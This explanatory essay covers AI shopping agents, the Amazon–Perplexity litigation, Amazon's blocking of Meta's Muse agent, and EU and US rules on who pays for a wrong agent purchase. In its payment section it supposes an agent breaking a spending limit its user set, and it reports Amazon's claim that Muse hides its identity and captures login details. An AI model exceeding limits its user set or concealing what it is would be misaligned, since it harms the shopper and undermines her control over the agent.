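The appeals court's rejection of Amazon's bid to block Perplexity was a narrow victory for the shopper's right to choose an agent. The judges limited the ruling to the facts before them and noted that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service. Amazon asked the full court to reconsider, calling Perplexity's tool "uniquely reckless", according to Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026)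 reports that the court left the ruling in place on 10 September.

Amazon then turned to contract law. On 20 September it began blocking Muse, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from the service. Shoppers who sent Muse to the store saw a popup saying that an unauthorised agent violated conditions "to which our customers have agreed". This shifts pressure from the agent's developer to shoppers, who may worry about losing their accounts. Amazon has already mistaken some human shoppers for bots, so people who don't use an agent could also be blocked.

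Amazon compares agents to food delivery apps, which it says should respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. The comparison is reasonable for an app that sells meals under its own brand. It fits less well when a customer uses an agent to buy through her own account at Amazon's price, since she could have placed the same order herself. Amazon also told reporters that Muse doesn't identify itself and appears to capture customers' login details. Perplexity says Amazon objects to agents because they "don't have eyeballs" for its advertising.

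On 21 September Amazon also filed an amended complaint accusing Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. *Perplexity Fights Uphill To Avoid Amazon Suit Over AI Tool* (Eslinger, 2026) reports that at a November hearing the judge indicated that at least one claim, about tinkering by Perplexity's employees, might be viable. In the latest ruling, around the start of December, the judge dismissed parts of the complaint but let Amazon pursue its claims about the Assistant on iPhones and iPads (Eslinger, 2026, *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*). These claims could matter a great deal if Amazon shows that Perplexity's own servers contact the store when people use the agent on those devices. The August ruling assumed that they didn't and left open how the court would treat different facts.

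A complete win for either side would not clearly protect shoppers. If stores could exclude every outside agent, Amazon could control both the ranking and the only agent allowed to read it, which Affonso suggests regulators might prevent. If stores had to admit every agent, they would have trouble stopping one that leaked passwords. A rule that made agents identify themselves and let stores block them only for specific faults would address both problems. Someone would have to settle disputes about those faults, and a small agent developer would need a quick decision.

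### Who pays for a wrong purchase

The main question in payment law is whether the shopper authorised a payment, which is harder to answer when an agent does the buying. Existing rules protect Nadia best against thieves and faulty goods, and least against her own agent's poor decisions.

| What went wrong | Who probably bears the loss |
|---|---|
| The seller sent a faulty or different product | The seller |
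| A thief used Nadia's payment details | Mostly her bank or card company |
| The agent broke a limit she had set | Unclear, and possibly Nadia until she wins a dispute |
| The agent kept to her limits but chose badly | Nadia, unless she can return the product |

In the EU, a bank must promptly refund a payment that the customer didn't authorise. If someone stole her card, she usually bears no more than €50 of the loss, unless she acted fraudulently or with gross negligence. A bank might argue that giving a shopping agent her password was grossly negligent. The bank's record that somebody used the card is not necessarily enough to prove that she authorised the payment.

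A signed mandate is better evidence. It supports Nadia's claim if she signed a €250 limit and the agent spent €400, but it will probably defeat her claim if she signed the €400 basket without reading it.

EU payment rules generally require the shopper's bank to authenticate an online payment with a code tied to the exact amount and recipient. This works well when the shopper is at their phone to approve the basket. An agent that buys overnight, at a price nobody knew in advance, needs an arrangement that the shopper and the bank have already accepted. If that arrangement is vague, they could end up disputing what the shopper agreed to.

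American credit card law caps a cardholder's liability for unauthorised use at $50. But use is unauthorised only if the person who used the card had no actual, implied or apparent authority and the cardholder received no benefit. A shopper who gave an agent her card and received the goods it bought would struggle on both points. For debit cards, the protection generally doesn't cover payments by a person the customer gave her card or code to, until she tells the bank to stop accepting them.

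It is unclear whether that exception covers software, since an agent may not be a "person". The appeals court called the Assistant a tool and not a person under the hacking law. If a court took the same view of debit payments, the exception wouldn't apply, but Nadia could still lose, because a bank could argue that she had used a tool to make the purchase herself.

The shopper may also have a claim against the company that made the agent. According to Mondaq's *Web Scraping Digest*, the August ruling suggests that a developer is not automatically responsible for an agent's activity. The judges expressly left open whether Perplexity could be liable in other contexts, including for negligence and other wrongs. Even if it could be, few people would hire a lawyer over a €240 vacuum cleaner. A promise from the agent company to refund purchases outside a signed limit would help more and give the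 company a reason to enforce the limit properly.

For many mistaken purchases, the right to return goods matters more than these rules. The EU's 14-day right to withdraw from online purchases applies whether the shopper or her agent made the mistake. US federal law has no general equivalent, so American shoppers often depend on the store's return policy.

The EU right of withdrawal doesn't cover everything either. If the agent buys a concert ticket for the wrong Saturday, Nadia generally can't withdraw from the purchase, and a €250 spending limit won't stop the agent from buying a €90 ticket. The agent should therefore show her the date and wait for her approval before it buys the ticket, even if it reorders her dishwasher tablets without asking.
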